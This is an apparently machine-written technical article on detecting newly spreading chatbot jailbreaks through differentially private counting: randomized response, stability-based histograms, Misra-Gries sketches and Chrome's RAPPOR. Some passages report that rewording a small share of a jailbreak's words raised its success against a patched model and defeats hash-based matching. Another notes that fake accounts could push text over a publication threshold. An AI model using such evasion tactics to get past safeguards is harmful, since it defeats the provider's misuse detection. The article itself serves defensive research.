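# Detecting new chatbot misuse without reading conversations: local differential privacy and stability-based thresholds

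## What a developer wants to learn from chat traffic, and how noise protects users

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a statistic published from personal data would have come out with nearly the same probability whether or not any one person's data was included. Researchers introduced it in 2006, and the US Census Bureau, Google, Apple and the Wikimedia Foundation have all used it. A newer use is to help companies that run AI chatbots notice, without staff reading conversations, when a new kind of misuse is spreading among their users.

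Two kinds of methods are meant to do this. In one, each user's device randomizes a short report before sending it, so the company never holds a reliable value for any single person. In the other, the company collects exact counts, adds random noise, and publishes only the items whose noisy count clears a threshold. The two methods differ greatly in how many people must do something before it shows up in the results.

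### The task

Much chatbot misuse spreads by copying. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model past its safeguards. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 1,405 jailbreaks collected from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They were traced to 803 accounts, most of which shared a jailbreak only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. One of the most effective prompts stayed online for over 240 days. The models in that study are obsolete, but the time scale suggests that a developer who spots a jailbreak in its first week could prevent months of use.

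Having people read chat traffic is a poor option. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, gives three reasons: users tell chatbots sensitive things, the material can distress reviewers, and millions of messages arrive every day. Automated searches for known abuse find only what somebody knows to search for. Tamkin and colleagues wanted to find "unknown unknowns", the uses and risks that nobody at the company had thought to list.

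Learning about misuse from chat traffic is a narrower job than preventing misuse in general. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, models that each check for one type of violation during a conversation and can lead the company to alter or stop a reply. It also describes action against accounts, from warnings to termination. The company also monitors harmful traffic across many prompts and accounts, which is the only one of these three jobs that requires counting. It does this to learn how common a harm is and to find attack patterns that the other defences miss.

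One case in *Clio* shows why counting helps. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so a classifier that judged conversations one at a time had nothing to flag. The size of the group revealed the scheme, and staff with access to the accounts then investigated and removed them. A single user who asks once for help with something catastrophic will never stand out in a count, and Tamkin and colleagues say their system is no use for catching such requests.

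A differentially private count also cannot identify an offender, because differential privacy is designed to prevent the count from reliably revealing that a particular person used a jailbreak.

### What the guarantee states

Exact statistics can expose people even without names. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) gives the example of a company that announces an average salary of $500,000 across 25 employees, hires one more person, and then announces an average of $505,000. Anyone can calculate that the new employee earns $630,000. Exact daily counts of sensitive chat topics would expose users in the same way if an outsider knew who had just joined or left. Adding noise to the counts removes that certainty, and differential privacy provides a way to determine how much noise is enough.

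Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A randomized program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

One person's presence can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from the small extra term δ. When ε is 0, the output cannot depend on the data, so it is perfectly private but useless. The factor is 1.11 when ε is 0.1, 2.72 when ε is 1, and about 22,000 when ε is 10. An ε of 10 is still a mathematical guarantee, but in the worst case it gives an individual very little protection.

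Delta allows for failures of that bound. Fioretto and colleagues note that practitioners usually choose a delta much smaller than 1/N, where N is the number of records. A program that picked one of N users at random and printed that user's data in full would satisfy the definition with a delta of about 1/N, so for ten million users, a delta of one in ten million is too large.

The promise covers a person's contribution to the data, but not everything that others might learn about the person. Suppose a smoker joins a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer, and the smoker's insurer then raises the premium. Fioretto and colleagues do not count this as a privacy violation, because the study would have reached the same finding without that participant. The same reasoning applies to chat statistics. If a report shows that a jailbreak is popular on some forum, the forum's regulars may come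 under suspicion, including those who never used it.

### Who adds the noise

In the central model, a trusted party or program sees the raw data and adds noise to the results. A count of users can need very little noise, because adding or removing one person changes it by at most 1. It is enough to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, with scale 1/ε. At ε = 1, the noisy count is within 3 of the true count 95% of the time, whether there are a thousand users or a billion. These figures assume that each user is counted only once. If one user could add ten to the total, the noise would have to be ten times as large.

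In the local model, each person's phone or laptop randomizes its own report before sending it, so nobody else, including the collector, gets the raw data. Hsu, Khanna and Roth (2018), in *Distributed Private Heavy Hitters*, give the example of a website administrator who wants to know which sites send the most visitors. Visitors may not want to reveal where they came from, and they communicate directly with the administrator's server, with no trusted third party to add up the counts.

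The local model is less accurate than the central model, in which a program adds noise once, to the total. In the local model every one of the n users adds noise, and although much of it cancels out, what remains grows with the square root of n. Hsu and colleagues proved that every local algorithm has an error of at least order √n, even when there are only two possible answers.

### Warner's spinner, by hand

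The basic local method comes from survey research. Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) proposed a way to question people who would rather lie or refuse to answer than confide in an interviewer. Out of the interviewer's sight, the respondent spins a spinner that points to Group A with probability p and to Group B otherwise, then says only whether it pointed to their own group. Warner also gave an equivalent version that is easier to follow, in which the spinner points to "true" with probability p and to "false" otherwise, and the respondent makes a true or false statement accordingly.

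Suppose the question is whether a user tried a certain jailbreak today. Those who did say yes with probability p, and those who did not say yes with probability 1 − p. The definition of differential privacy caps the ratio of the two at e^ε, and solving for p gives

p = e^ε / (e^ε + 1).

At epsilon 1 this is 2.718 / 3.718, or 0.731. A user tells the truth 73.1% of the time and lies the other 26.9%.

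The collector knows these odds and can undo them for the group. If T of the n users tried the jailbreak, the expected number of yes answers is

Y = 0.731 T + 0.269 (n − T) = 0.269 n + 0.462 T,

and so the estimate of T is (Y − 0.269 n) / 0.462.

If 1,000 of 10,000 users tried it, on average 731 of them say yes, and so do 2,421 of the other 9,000, for a total of 3,152. If none had tried it, the 10,000 users would produce an average of 2,690 yes answers. The developer subtracts 2,690 from 3,152 and divides the remaining 462 by 0.462, which gives the correct count of 1,000 even though more than three quarters of the yes answers were false.

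The estimate is right only on average. In any one survey the spinners land a little unevenly, and when few users hold the item, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.96 √n. For 10,000 users this is 96 people, which matters little for a count of 1,000 but would swamp a count of 50. Warner expressed the same loss of precision in terms of sample size. With p at 0.75, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 1.1, and a population split evenly between the groups, a survey needs about 400 respondents to match the precision of 100 people answering directly and honestly. Warner argued that people do not answer such questions honestly, so the noisier method could still be more accurate.

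Estimates become less accurate as the list of possible answers grows. *Local Differential Privacy* (Bebensee, 2019) gives the general formula for k possible answers, in which a device reports the true one with probability e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1). With 1,000 listed jailbreaks and an epsilon of 1, a device would report the true one 0.27% of the time. Later protocols encode the answer more efficiently, but the square-root error remains.

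### Asking again, and what counts as one person

The collector learns little from a single randomized answer. Suppose 1 user in 5,000 has tried the jailbreak. A yes multiplies the odds that a particular user has tried it by e, or about 2.72, which raises the chance to about 1 in 1,840, too low to fairly accuse anyone. Now suppose the collector asks every day for a week, each device spins again each time, and people who use the jailbreak use it daily. Seven yeses from the same user multiply the odds by e⁷, or about 1,100, which raises the chance to 18%.

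Privacy losses add up under a rule called composition. If one analysis of a group of people has privacy loss ε₁ and a second has ε₂, the two together have a loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂. This holds because the analyses draw their noise independently, so the probabilities of their outputs multiply, and so do the bounds e^ε₁ and e^ε₂. Hsu and colleagues cite a sharper result for long series of very small analyses, in which the total loss grows with the square root of their number but delta is no longer zero. For a handful of daily reports at epsilon 1, plain addition is the rule to use.

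An epsilon therefore means little unless one knows what it protects, which *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) calls the privacy unit. The unit can be everything a user ever did, everything they did in a day, or a single event such as one conversation. The guarantee weakens predictably as the unit grows. If a program protects single conversations at epsilon 1, a person with 40 conversations in the data is protected only at epsilon 40.

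The same system can have very different privacy guarantees depending on the period they cover. *DPolicy* (2025) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes daily page-view statistics with an epsilon of 0.8 per user per day. If the foundation also capped each user at 70 counted visits a month, it could state a guarantee for the whole month, with an epsilon of 6.72. The daily figure is relevant to a user concerned about what they did on a single day, and the monthly figure to one who wants to hide a month-long habit.

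The word "user" is also ambiguous, because a company sees accounts rather than people. One person may have several accounts, and several people may share one. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) notes that protecting each user ID is not the same as protecting each person. This matters for misuse detection because people who abuse a service at scale often use many accounts.

### Whom the noise guards against

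Adding noise on the device protects users from the collector only if the collector does not already have the data. The provider of an ordinary cloud chatbot does, because users' text must reach its servers for the model to answer. If a phone sent the provider a randomized report of whether its owner used a jailbreak today, the provider could ignore the report and read the prompts.

The local model fits cases where the provider can't read the text, such as an assistant that runs entirely on the user's phone or a service that encrypts messages so the provider can't read them. Business customers may also keep their own logs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes an arrangement in which the activity data for misuse detection can stay in the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Such a customer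 could randomize a report before sharing it.

For everyone else the central model is the natural choice. It protects against different people, limiting what company analysts, managers, outside researchers and the public can learn about an individual from the results. This protection matters even against people who never see the logs. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone in that position could extract private information from aggregate chat summaries. The central model's guarantee holds regardless of what readers already know or how much computing power they have, and further processing of the output does not weaken it. A language model can therefore turn noisy counts into a readable report, as long as it does not go back to the raw conversations.

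The central model does not stop an engineer with the right password, or a thief, from reading the raw logs. Fioretto and colleagues treat this as a data security problem that needs encryption and access controls, and they warn that a central store is a single point of failure. When a provider says "our reports are differentially private," that promise covers the reports but not the raw logs.

### What to count

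Every method here counts items, so someone has to define an item. The simplest choice is the exact prompt. A program can use a hash function to turn each prompt into a short fingerprint, then count the fingerprints. This works when copies are identical. Anthropic, for example, compares hashes of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. Hashing works badly for prompts because changing one word produces an entirely different fingerprint.

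Users of jailbreaks also have a reason to change words. In November 2023 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that resisted most of the jailbreaks Shen and colleagues had collected. When they reworded the most effective ones, changing 1% of the words raised the success rate from 0.477 to 0.517, changing 5% raised it to 0.778, and changing 10% raised it to 0.857. The average jailbreak in their collection was 555 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, so 1% is about half a dozen small edits. If 2,000 people each edited the same jailbreak differently, a table of hashes would show 2,000 prompts with one user each.

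Most systems therefore count something coarser. They can count templates, the common patterns that remain when users reword a prompt or insert their own request. They can also count labels that a model attaches to conversations. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), for example, counts keywords. Tamkin and colleagues report that grouping conversations by meaning caught several abuse campaigns whose formats simple text matching would have missed.

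Labels also introduce errors. A broad label can hide a new misuse in an old category, and if the labelling model describes one behaviour in several ways, it splits that behaviour's count across several labels. If a pattern doubles every day, splitting its count equally among eight labels delays detection by three days.

*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a study of image-generation prompts, asks multiple-choice questions about each conversation and counts the answers. Fixing the possible answers in advance makes counting easy, but a misuse nobody foresaw can at best be counted as "other". Free-form labels can describe new kinds of misuse, but an unchecked label might contain a customer's name or a diagnosis, so publishing it requires a threshold as well as noise.

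### A jailbreak that doubles every day

Methods are easier to compare on the same problem. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and each sends one report a day. A new jailbreak template appears, 2,000 people use it on day 1, and the number doubles daily. Assume also that the labelling is perfect, so every reworded copy counts as the same item.

| Day | Users of the template | Share of all users |
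|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 0.04% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 0.08% |
| 4 | 16,000 | 0.16% |
| 5 | 32,000 | 0.32% |
| 6 | 64,000 | 0.64% |
| 7 | 128,000 | 1.28% |
| 8 | 256,000 | 2.56% |

The doubling cannot last beyond day 13, when 8.2 million people would be using the template. The important measure is the day on which each method would reveal the template.

In the easiest case, the developer already has the template on a list and asks only about that template, with an epsilon of 1 per user per day. In the central model, the template is detectable on day 1 because the count of 2,000 is far above the noise, which is about 3 in either direction.

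With Warner's method, the estimate for 10 million users has a standard deviation of about 3,030, so the 2,000 users of day 1 are too few to stand out from the noise. If the developer sets the alarm at three standard deviations, or an estimate of about 9,100, daily checks will produce roughly one false alarm every two years. The template has about one chance in three of setting off the alarm on day 3 and is nearly certain to do so on day 4. That is a delay of only three days, but by then eight times as many people are using the jailbreak, and every user who spun again each day has reached an epsilon of 4.

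The local method is much less sensitive for small services. With 10 million users, the alarm level of 9,100 is 0.09% of users. With 100,000 users, it would be about 910 people, or 0.9%, so the share of users misusing the chatbot has to be ten times as large before the local method detects it.

All this makes both methods look better than they are, because on day 1 nobody has the template on a list. A central program can see the new template in its data but must avoid publishing something that only one person wrote. Local collection is harder because the developer doesn't know which template to ask about.

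## Search logs: publishing only the queries that many people made

Search companies faced this problem before chatbot developers did. A search log, like a chat log, contains text that people typed without expecting anyone to read it, and nobody can list in advance everything it might contain. Researchers wanted such logs to study how people phrase queries and to test search methods on real data, and in the summer of 2006 AOL, a US internet company, gave them one.

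The World Privacy Forum's *Public Comments* (2006), a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, describes how AOL posted 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 accounts on a public research site around July 31, 2006. The queries dated from March to May of that year. Each record gave the query, the time to the second and, if the user had clicked on a result, the website's domain. AOL had replaced account names with numbers, but each account kept the same number, so anyone could read three months of an account's searches in order. AOL took the files down about a week later, after other people had copied them.

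Within days of AOL's release of search logs, a New York Times reporter identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, who had searched for landscapers in her town and for her friends' diseases. AOL's chief technology officer resigned, and the company fired two employees (Korolova, Kenthapadi and colleagues, *Releasing Search Queries and Clicks Privately*, 2009).

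Removing the names failed because the queries themselves contained identifying details. People search for their own names and addresses, and some type in credit card numbers, so a single query can identify someone. Hashing the words does not fix this. Korolova and colleagues cite work by Kumar and others, who reversed the hashes by comparing their frequencies with those of words in another log. A developer who counts fingerprints of prompts should treat the table as sensitive too.

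### A table instead of a log

Korolova and colleagues published a table of queries and clicks instead of the log itself. Their program first keeps only each user's first d queries and first few clicks. It counts how often each remaining query occurs, adds Laplace noise, and selects the query if the noisy count is above a threshold. For each selected query, it publishes a second count with fresh noise, because the noisy counts that cleared the threshold are too high on average. It also publishes a noisy click count for each of the top ten results. The addresses of those results need no threshold, since anyone can see them by searching for the query.

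Balcer and Vadhan (2018), in *Differential Privacy on Finite Computers*, credit this work with introducing the method now called the stability-based histogram. The method is easiest to derive when each user contributes one item. In that case, the program counts how many users contributed each item that occurs in the data, adds independent Laplace noise with scale 1/ε to each count, and publishes the items whose noisy counts are above T.

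Adding a user whose item is already in the data raises that item's count by 1, and noise of scale 1/ε is enough to hide the change. Dropping the low counts afterwards cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, because it only processes the noisy counts.

If nobody else had the item, the noise is not enough. The item could not have appeared in the table without this user, so anyone who sees it there knows that the user is in the data. T has to make this very unlikely. The true count is 1, so the item gets through only if the noise is greater than T − 1. Laplace noise of scale 1/ε exceeds a positive number x with probability ½ e^(−εx), which gives

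Pr[item appears] = ½ e^(−ε(T − 1)).

Setting this equal to δ and solving for T gives

T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ)) / ε.

At an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 10⁻⁸, T is 1 + ln(50,000,000), or 18.7, so an item needs about 19 users to have an even chance of appearing. When the user joins, the outputs without the new item become less likely by a factor of only 1 − δ, well within the factor of e^ε that the definition allows.

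Dividing delta by ten adds only 2.3 users to T, while halving epsilon nearly doubles T.

Other versions give a higher threshold. Balcer and Vadhan describe one by Bun, Nissim and Stemmer that uses noise of scale 2/ε. It compares datasets that differ in the value of one person's record, whereas the derivation above compares datasets with and without that person. Changing a record lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so the noise must mask a total change of 2 instead of 1. With this noise, the same calculation gives a T of about 36.

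The derivation also assumes exact arithmetic. Mironov showed in 2012 that common implementations of Laplace noise leak information through the way computers round numbers. Balcer and Vadhan designed versions that use only whole-number arithmetic.

### Why delta cannot be zero

The program publishes only items that occur in the data, so an item with no users has no chance of appearing. If the chance for an item with n users is p(n), the definition of differential privacy requires

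p(n) ≤ e^ε × p(n − 1) + δ, with p(0) = 0.

If δ is 0, then p(1), p(2) and so on must all be 0 for any number of users, so the program could never publish anything. If δ is positive, p(1) can be at most δ and p(2) at most δ(1 + e^ε), and the limit then grows by a factor of roughly e^ε with each additional user. About 18 additional users are needed to raise the limit from one in a hundred million to a reasonable chance.

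The alternative is to add noise to the count of every possible item, including items that nobody used. Any item could then be published by chance, so delta can be 0. But the threshold has to exclude nearly all of the unused items, so it grows with the logarithm of the number of possible items. Suppose an item can be any text of 555 tokens, the average length of a jailbreak in Shen and colleagues' collection, with 50,000 choices for each token. At epsilon 1, the threshold would be about 6,000 users, and the program would still publish about one random string per run.

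Balcer and Vadhan also proved that when the number of possible items is very large, any private method that outputs a short list must have errors of order ln(1/δ)/ε on some of the counts.

### Several items per user

People make more than one search a week, and they have more than one conversation with a chatbot. Suppose each user can contribute ten different items. One person can now change ten counts, so the noise needs a scale of 10/ε. One person may also bring ten items that nobody else has, and the chance that any of them gets through must stay below δ. The threshold becomes

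T = 1 + 10 × ln(10/(2δ)) / ε,

which is about 201 at the same settings. Korolova and colleagues get 210, because they also allow for a user who makes the same query ten times.

A developer can avoid this by keeping one item per user, but then most of the data goes unused. Korolova and colleagues measured the trade-off on one week of a major search engine's logs from October 2007. They set epsilon at 2.3, so that one person could change the odds by a factor of 10, and delta at 10⁻⁵. With one query per user, the threshold was 5.7 and the published table included up to 0.75% of the distinct queries. With 20 per user, the threshold rose to 140. Queries made more than 170 times were then almost certain to appear, and those made fewer than 110 times were almost certain not to. The table held about 0.1% of the distinct queries, but these accounted for about 34% of all searches that week, the largest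 share at any limit they tried.

Keeping only a user's first queries works poorly for misuse detection, because it would miss a jailbreak sent after 20 ordinary questions. Later methods pick a random sample of each user's items, so the jailbreak might be included.

Korolova and colleagues then used a full year of logs to test whether the table was still useful. It included queries as specific as "how to tie a windsor knot." Among searches containing "fear of", the nine most common fears were the same in the table as in the raw log, though in a slightly different order. The table was less useful for suggesting advertising keywords. It produced 14% to 25% as many suggestions as the raw log when starting from the pages of one shoe retailer's website, and 4% to 7% when starting from websites about depression and suicide. A table like this loses the most on topics where searches are few and varied,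 and early searches related to a new kind of misuse are likely to be both.

The privacy protection in these tests was weaker than the settings suggest. Korolova and colleagues advise keeping delta below 1 divided by the number of users, so a delta of 10⁻⁵ is small enough only for a log with fewer than 100,000 users. The epsilon of 2.3 covers only the choice of queries, and publishing the counts adds to it. In the year-long test they did not limit how many clicks each user contributed, so the guarantee does not strictly hold for the click counts. Correcting the delta would have reduced coverage only slightly. On the one-week log, a delta of 10⁻⁶ lowered the share of searches covered from 33.4% to 32.6%.

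### Better ways to choose

Choosing which unlisted items to publish is called partition selection. When each user has one item, there is almost nothing left to improve, because Desfontaines and colleagues found the best possible rule in 2022. Their rule makes the probability of publishing an item with n users as high as the privacy definition allows, given the probability for n − 1 users. At an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 10⁻⁸, an item with 19 users has a 77% chance of being published under this rule and a 62% chance with Laplace noise and a threshold. With 25 users, publication is almost certain under either method. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (Harrison and Manurangsi, 2026) extends the rule to another form of the privacy guarantee.

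The gain is larger when users have several items each. In the weighted Gaussian mechanism, a user with ten items adds 1/√10 to each item's count instead of 1, and the program adds noise from the normal distribution. *Missing Mass for Differentially Private Domain Discovery* (Dick, Joseph and Raman, 2026) gives the formula for the mechanism's threshold. At the settings used here, an item whose users all have ten items needs about 102 users to reach the threshold, half as many as with the simple method.

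Gopi, Gulhane and colleagues (2020), in *Differentially Private Set Union*, pointed out that contributions are also wasted when popular items finish far above the threshold, because the excess could have helped other items reach it. Their method lets each user's contribution depend on what earlier users gave. This publishes more items, but the program has to process users one at a time, which is slow for a large service.

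Later methods are designed to get the same benefit while splitting the work across many machines. *DP-SIPS* (Swanberg, Desfontaines and Haney, 2023) runs the simple method several times, removing the items already published and spending more of the privacy budget in each round. *Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting* (2025) presents algorithms that adjust how much weight each user gives to each item.

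Harrison and Manurangsi improved both kinds of method by changing the final step. Instead of adding Gaussian noise and applying a threshold, their version directly chooses the probability of publishing each item. It published 13% to 24% more items on six datasets of posts, reviews and articles. However, it doesn't publish counts, so a developer watching for growth would have to use extra privacy budget to get them.

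I would not expect these improvements to matter much for spotting a spreading jailbreak.

Dick and colleagues note that the methods that go through users in order often publish about twice as many items as the weighted Gaussian mechanism. But the weighted Gaussian mechanism, which is simpler, came within 5% of those methods in how much of the data the published items cover, so the extra items are mostly rare. And if a pattern doubles every day, even halving the threshold reveals it only one day sooner.

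### Counting with little memory

These methods assume the program can keep an exact count of every item. Ten million short reports fit easily on one server, but a larger service may want to count items as they arrive. The Misra-Gries sketch, a method from 1982, does this with a fixed number of counters, k. When an item already has a counter, the program adds 1 to it. A new item gets a free counter if there is one. If none is free, the program instead subtracts 1 from every counter and frees those that reach zero. After n reports, each count is at most n/(k + 1) below the true count.

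With ten million reports and 10,000 counters, that error is at most 1,000, so a template with 2,000 users keeps its counter. With 1,000 counters, the error could be almost 10,000, so the template in the running example would not be guaranteed a counter until day 4, when it has 16,000 users.

Making the sketch private is difficult because a single extra report can lower all k counters at once. An earlier method therefore added noise in proportion to k. *Better Differentially Private Approximate Histograms and Heavy Hitters using the Misra-Gries Sketch* (Lebeda and Tětek, 2023) proves that an extra report changes either one counter by 1 or all of them by 1 in the same direction. Its method hides a change to one counter by adding separate noise to each, and a change to all of them by adding the same random number to every counter. The threshold is 1 + 2 ln(3/δ)/ε, or about 40 at the settings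 used here. The paper also shows that another published method used noise suited to exact counts, and so did not provide the claimed privacy.

SpaceSaving, a related sketch, gives a new item the smallest counter and adds 1 to it, so it overcounts where Misra-Gries undercounts. In *An Iconic Heavy Hitter Algorithm Made Private*, Holland (2025) built the first differentially private version and found it more useful than private Misra-Gries with the same memory. The private versions of both sketches protect a single report, so they protect a user's full day of activity only if each user sends one report a day.

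Sampling can replace the noise. *Sample and Threshold Differential Privacy* (Bharadwaj and Cormode, 2021) describes a method that includes each user with a probability of about 10% and publishes the items that occur at least 20 times in the sample. This gives an epsilon of 1 and a delta below 10⁻⁸. An item needs roughly 190 users to reach 20 in the sample, but the program never has to process data from the other 90% of users. A fixed minimum without noise or sampling, such as the one in Anthropic's Clio, does not guarantee differential privacy.

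### The jailbreak on day 1

In the running example, each user sends one report a day, so the threshold is about 19. The new template has 2,000 users on day 1 and the noise rarely exceeds 3, so the template appears in the first day's table even though nobody had listed it. If its number of users had been doubling daily before then, the program would have published it six days before day 1, at 31 users. With ten items per user and a threshold of 201, the program would have published it three days before day 1, at 250 users.

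The threshold barely depends on the size of the service. A company with a billion users might lower delta to 10⁻¹⁰, which raises T only to about 23. By contrast, the local method's alarm level grows with the square root of the number of users.

Somebody still has to spot the template in the table, which lists nearly everything that more than about 20 of the ten million users did that day, most of it harmless. The developer can compare each table with the previous day's, or have a language model read the new entries, without any further loss of privacy. But each new daily table adds 1 to every user's total epsilon.

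A low threshold also makes the table easy to manipulate. Korolova and colleagues warn that an attacker could create enough accounts to push private text, such as somebody else's credit card number, over the threshold, and they had no defence against this. At the settings used here, 24 accounts would almost always be enough. An attacker could fill a developer's table with invented jailbreaks in the same way.

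### Three people with a dangerous request

Suppose only three users ask for help making a pathogen more contagious. At an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 10⁻⁸, the limit on p(n) means that p(3), the chance of publishing their query, is at most 10⁻⁸ × (1 + 2.72 + 7.39), or about one in nine million. This holds for every method that satisfies the guarantee and publishes only items that occur. The guarantee therefore hides small groups planning an attack as well as small groups of people with a rare diagnosis.

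Lowering the threshold to 3 users at the same delta would require an epsilon of about 8.9. One person's presence could then change the odds of an outcome by a factor of about 7,000, which would leave little of the privacy guarantee.

Listing the request in advance removes the need for a threshold, but a count of 3 is still hard to tell from noise that often reaches 2 or 3 in either direction. A broader label, such as questions about pathogens, might have thousands of users, so three more would not be noticeable. Collecting data for longer helps only if more people make the request. Three new people a day would total about 90 in a month, enough to exceed a threshold of 19 if each user contributes one item for the whole month, but the first of them would have had their answers for weeks by then.

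Catching such requests requires classifiers that check conversations one at a time, which must run on the raw conversations, without the protection that the table gives.

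## Chrome's RAPPOR: counting listed items with randomized response

Publishing a table of popular search queries requires a program that sees every user's raw queries. In 2014 Google tried to do without such a program in Chrome. Malicious software was changing people's homepages and search engines without their consent, and Google wanted to know which sites the software was promoting without collecting each user's settings directly. Google announced in the Chromium Blog post *Learning Statistics with Privacy, aided by the Flip of a Coin* that it was testing RAPPOR, a system in which each browser randomizes its own report.

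### From a homepage to a row of noisy bits

Warner's spinner handles a yes/no question, but a homepage can be any address on the web. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) first turns the address into a Bloom filter, a row of bits that are all 0 except at a few positions. Hash functions compute those positions from the text of the address. For homepages, Chrome used 128 bits and two hash functions, so each address normally set two bits to 1.

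The browser then randomizes this row twice. In the permanent step, it replaces each bit with a coin flip 75% of the time and keeps the true bit otherwise. It stores the resulting row and reuses it for every later report on the same homepage. This is called memoization, and it stops the collector from averaging away the noise over many reports, at least while the homepage stays the same.

In the instantaneous step, the browser draws a new row for each report. It sends a 1 with probability 75% where the stored bit is 1, and with probability 50% where the stored bit is 0. Without this step, the browser would send the same row every day, and the collector could use that row to track the browser.

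After both steps, 65.6% of bits that were truly 1 and 59.4% of bits that were truly 0 are reported as 1. The collector learns only from this gap of about six percentage points. A single report has an epsilon of 0.53. The epsilon for one unchanging homepage stays below 2.04, however many reports a browser sends about it.

### Decoding against a list

The server cannot recover an address from the noisy bits, so it starts with a list of candidate addresses and tests which would explain the totals. Two addresses may set the same bits, so RAPPOR permanently assigns each browser to one of several groups (32 in the homepage study), and each group uses different hash functions. Addresses that set the same bits in one group are unlikely to do so in every group.

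For each bit in each group, the server counts the 1s and subtracts the number that noise alone would produce, much as with Warner's spinner. It then runs a Lasso regression, a statistical method that fits the totals using few candidates and sets the counts of the rest to zero. Next, it uses an ordinary regression to estimate the counts and margins of error for the candidates Lasso kept. Finally, it requires stronger evidence for each candidate because it tested thousands at once.

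Erlingsson and colleagues first tested this on a million simulated reports. The method found 47 strings, including every string with a frequency above about 1% and two that nobody held. They also collected the names of running programs from 10,133 Windows computers, partly to see whether they could detect a malicious one called BADAPPLE.COM. RAPPOR identified ten programs, including BADAPPLE.COM, which it estimated at 2.6% of the 186,792 reports. Each report had an epsilon of 1.07, but the average computer sent 18 reports, so adding them gives an epsilon close to 20 for that computer.

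In the Chrome study, about 14 million users who had agreed to share usage statistics sent reports each day. The server tested 8,616 candidate addresses and found enough evidence of use for fewer than 0.5% of them, but these accounted for about 85% of all homepages. They included 31 domains that Google had not expected, though not necessarily all of these were malicious.

Erlingsson and colleagues "optimistically" put the detection limit at 0.1% of respondents, or about 14,000 browsers. That looks too low for one day of data. At Chrome's settings, their variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 20,800 browsers for a single domain, so an alarm set at three standard deviations would need about 62,000 browsers, or 0.45% of respondents. The same formula closely matches the errors of about 2,800 that they report for the simulation. Pooling several days of reports would reduce the fresh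 noise but not the stored noise.

### Other ways to encode the answer

RAPPOR is one example of a frequency oracle, a local-model protocol that estimates how many users hold any item the collector asks about. Wang, Blocki and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, showed that many such protocols share one estimator. A report "supports" an item if it is one that a holder of the item would be more likely to send. Let p be the probability that a holder's report supports the item, and q the probability that anyone else's does. If S of the n reports support the item, then

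estimate = (S − nq) / (p − q),

and for a rare item the variance is about

nq(1 − q) / (p − q)².

Warner's spinner is the case where p is 0.731 and q is 0.269 at epsilon 1. Its variance is 0.92n.

**Unary encoding** gives each listed item its own bit. A user's device sets the bit for its own item to 1 and all the others to 0, then randomizes every bit. A simple version of RAPPOR does this and treats 1s and 0s alike. Wang and colleagues found that it is better to protect the single 1 heavily and the many 0s lightly, because nearly all the noise in a rare item's count comes from people who don't have it. In their optimized version a 1 survives only half the time, while a 0 turns into a 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), or 26.9% at epsilon 1. The variance is then

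4n e^ε / (e^ε − 1)²,

which is 3.68n at epsilon 1, compared with 3.92n for the symmetric version. The drawback is the size of the report. With a million listed templates, each device would have to send a million bits.

**Local hashing** avoids this. Each device picks its own random hash function, which maps every possible item to one of a few values, and applies it to its item. It then randomizes the result and sends it with the name of the hash function. The best number of values is e^ε + 1, or about four at epsilon 1. A report supports every item that its hash function maps to the reported value, which is roughly a quarter of the list. The device's own item is in that quarter about half the time. This optimized local hashing has the same variance as optimized unary encoding, and the variance does not depend on the length of the list.

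The server does more work because it must apply every user's hash function to every item it checks. For ten million users and a million templates, that is ten trillion hash calculations. *Frequency Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (2021) proposes a faster approximate variant.

**Hadamard response** reduces the work by replacing random hash functions with a fixed pattern. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in half the columns. Each item gets a row, and the columns with a +1 in that row are the item's set. In the scheme described in *Communication Complexity in Locally Private Distribution Estimation and Heavy Hitters* (2019), the device reports a random column from its item's set with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), and otherwise a random column from outside the set. At epsilon 1, a device that holds the item sends a column from the item's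 set 73.1% of the time. A device that holds a different item does so half the time, because any two items' sets share half their columns.

The variance of this version is 4.68n at epsilon 1, so its standard deviation is about 13% higher than that of optimized local hashing. But the regular pattern lets the server estimate all the counts at once using a fast transform, in a number of steps that grows roughly with the number of users plus the number of items, rather than their product. Acharya, Sun and Zhang developed the method in *Hadamard Response* (2018) and showed that each user needs to send at most log₂ k + 2 bits for a list of k items, or 22 bits for a million templates. *Breaking the Communication-Privacy-Accuracy Trilemma* (2020) describes a variant in which each device sends a single randomized bit.

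For very short lists, naming an item directly, with some chance of naming a wrong one, is more accurate than any of these encodings. Wang and colleagues calculate that this holds when there are fewer than 3e^ε + 2 possible answers, which means ten or fewer at epsilon 1.

### Why the error grows with the square root

As with Warner's spinner, the standard deviation in all these protocols is proportional to √n. A better encoding can shrink the constant in front of √n, but no local protocol can make the standard deviation grow more slowly than √n.

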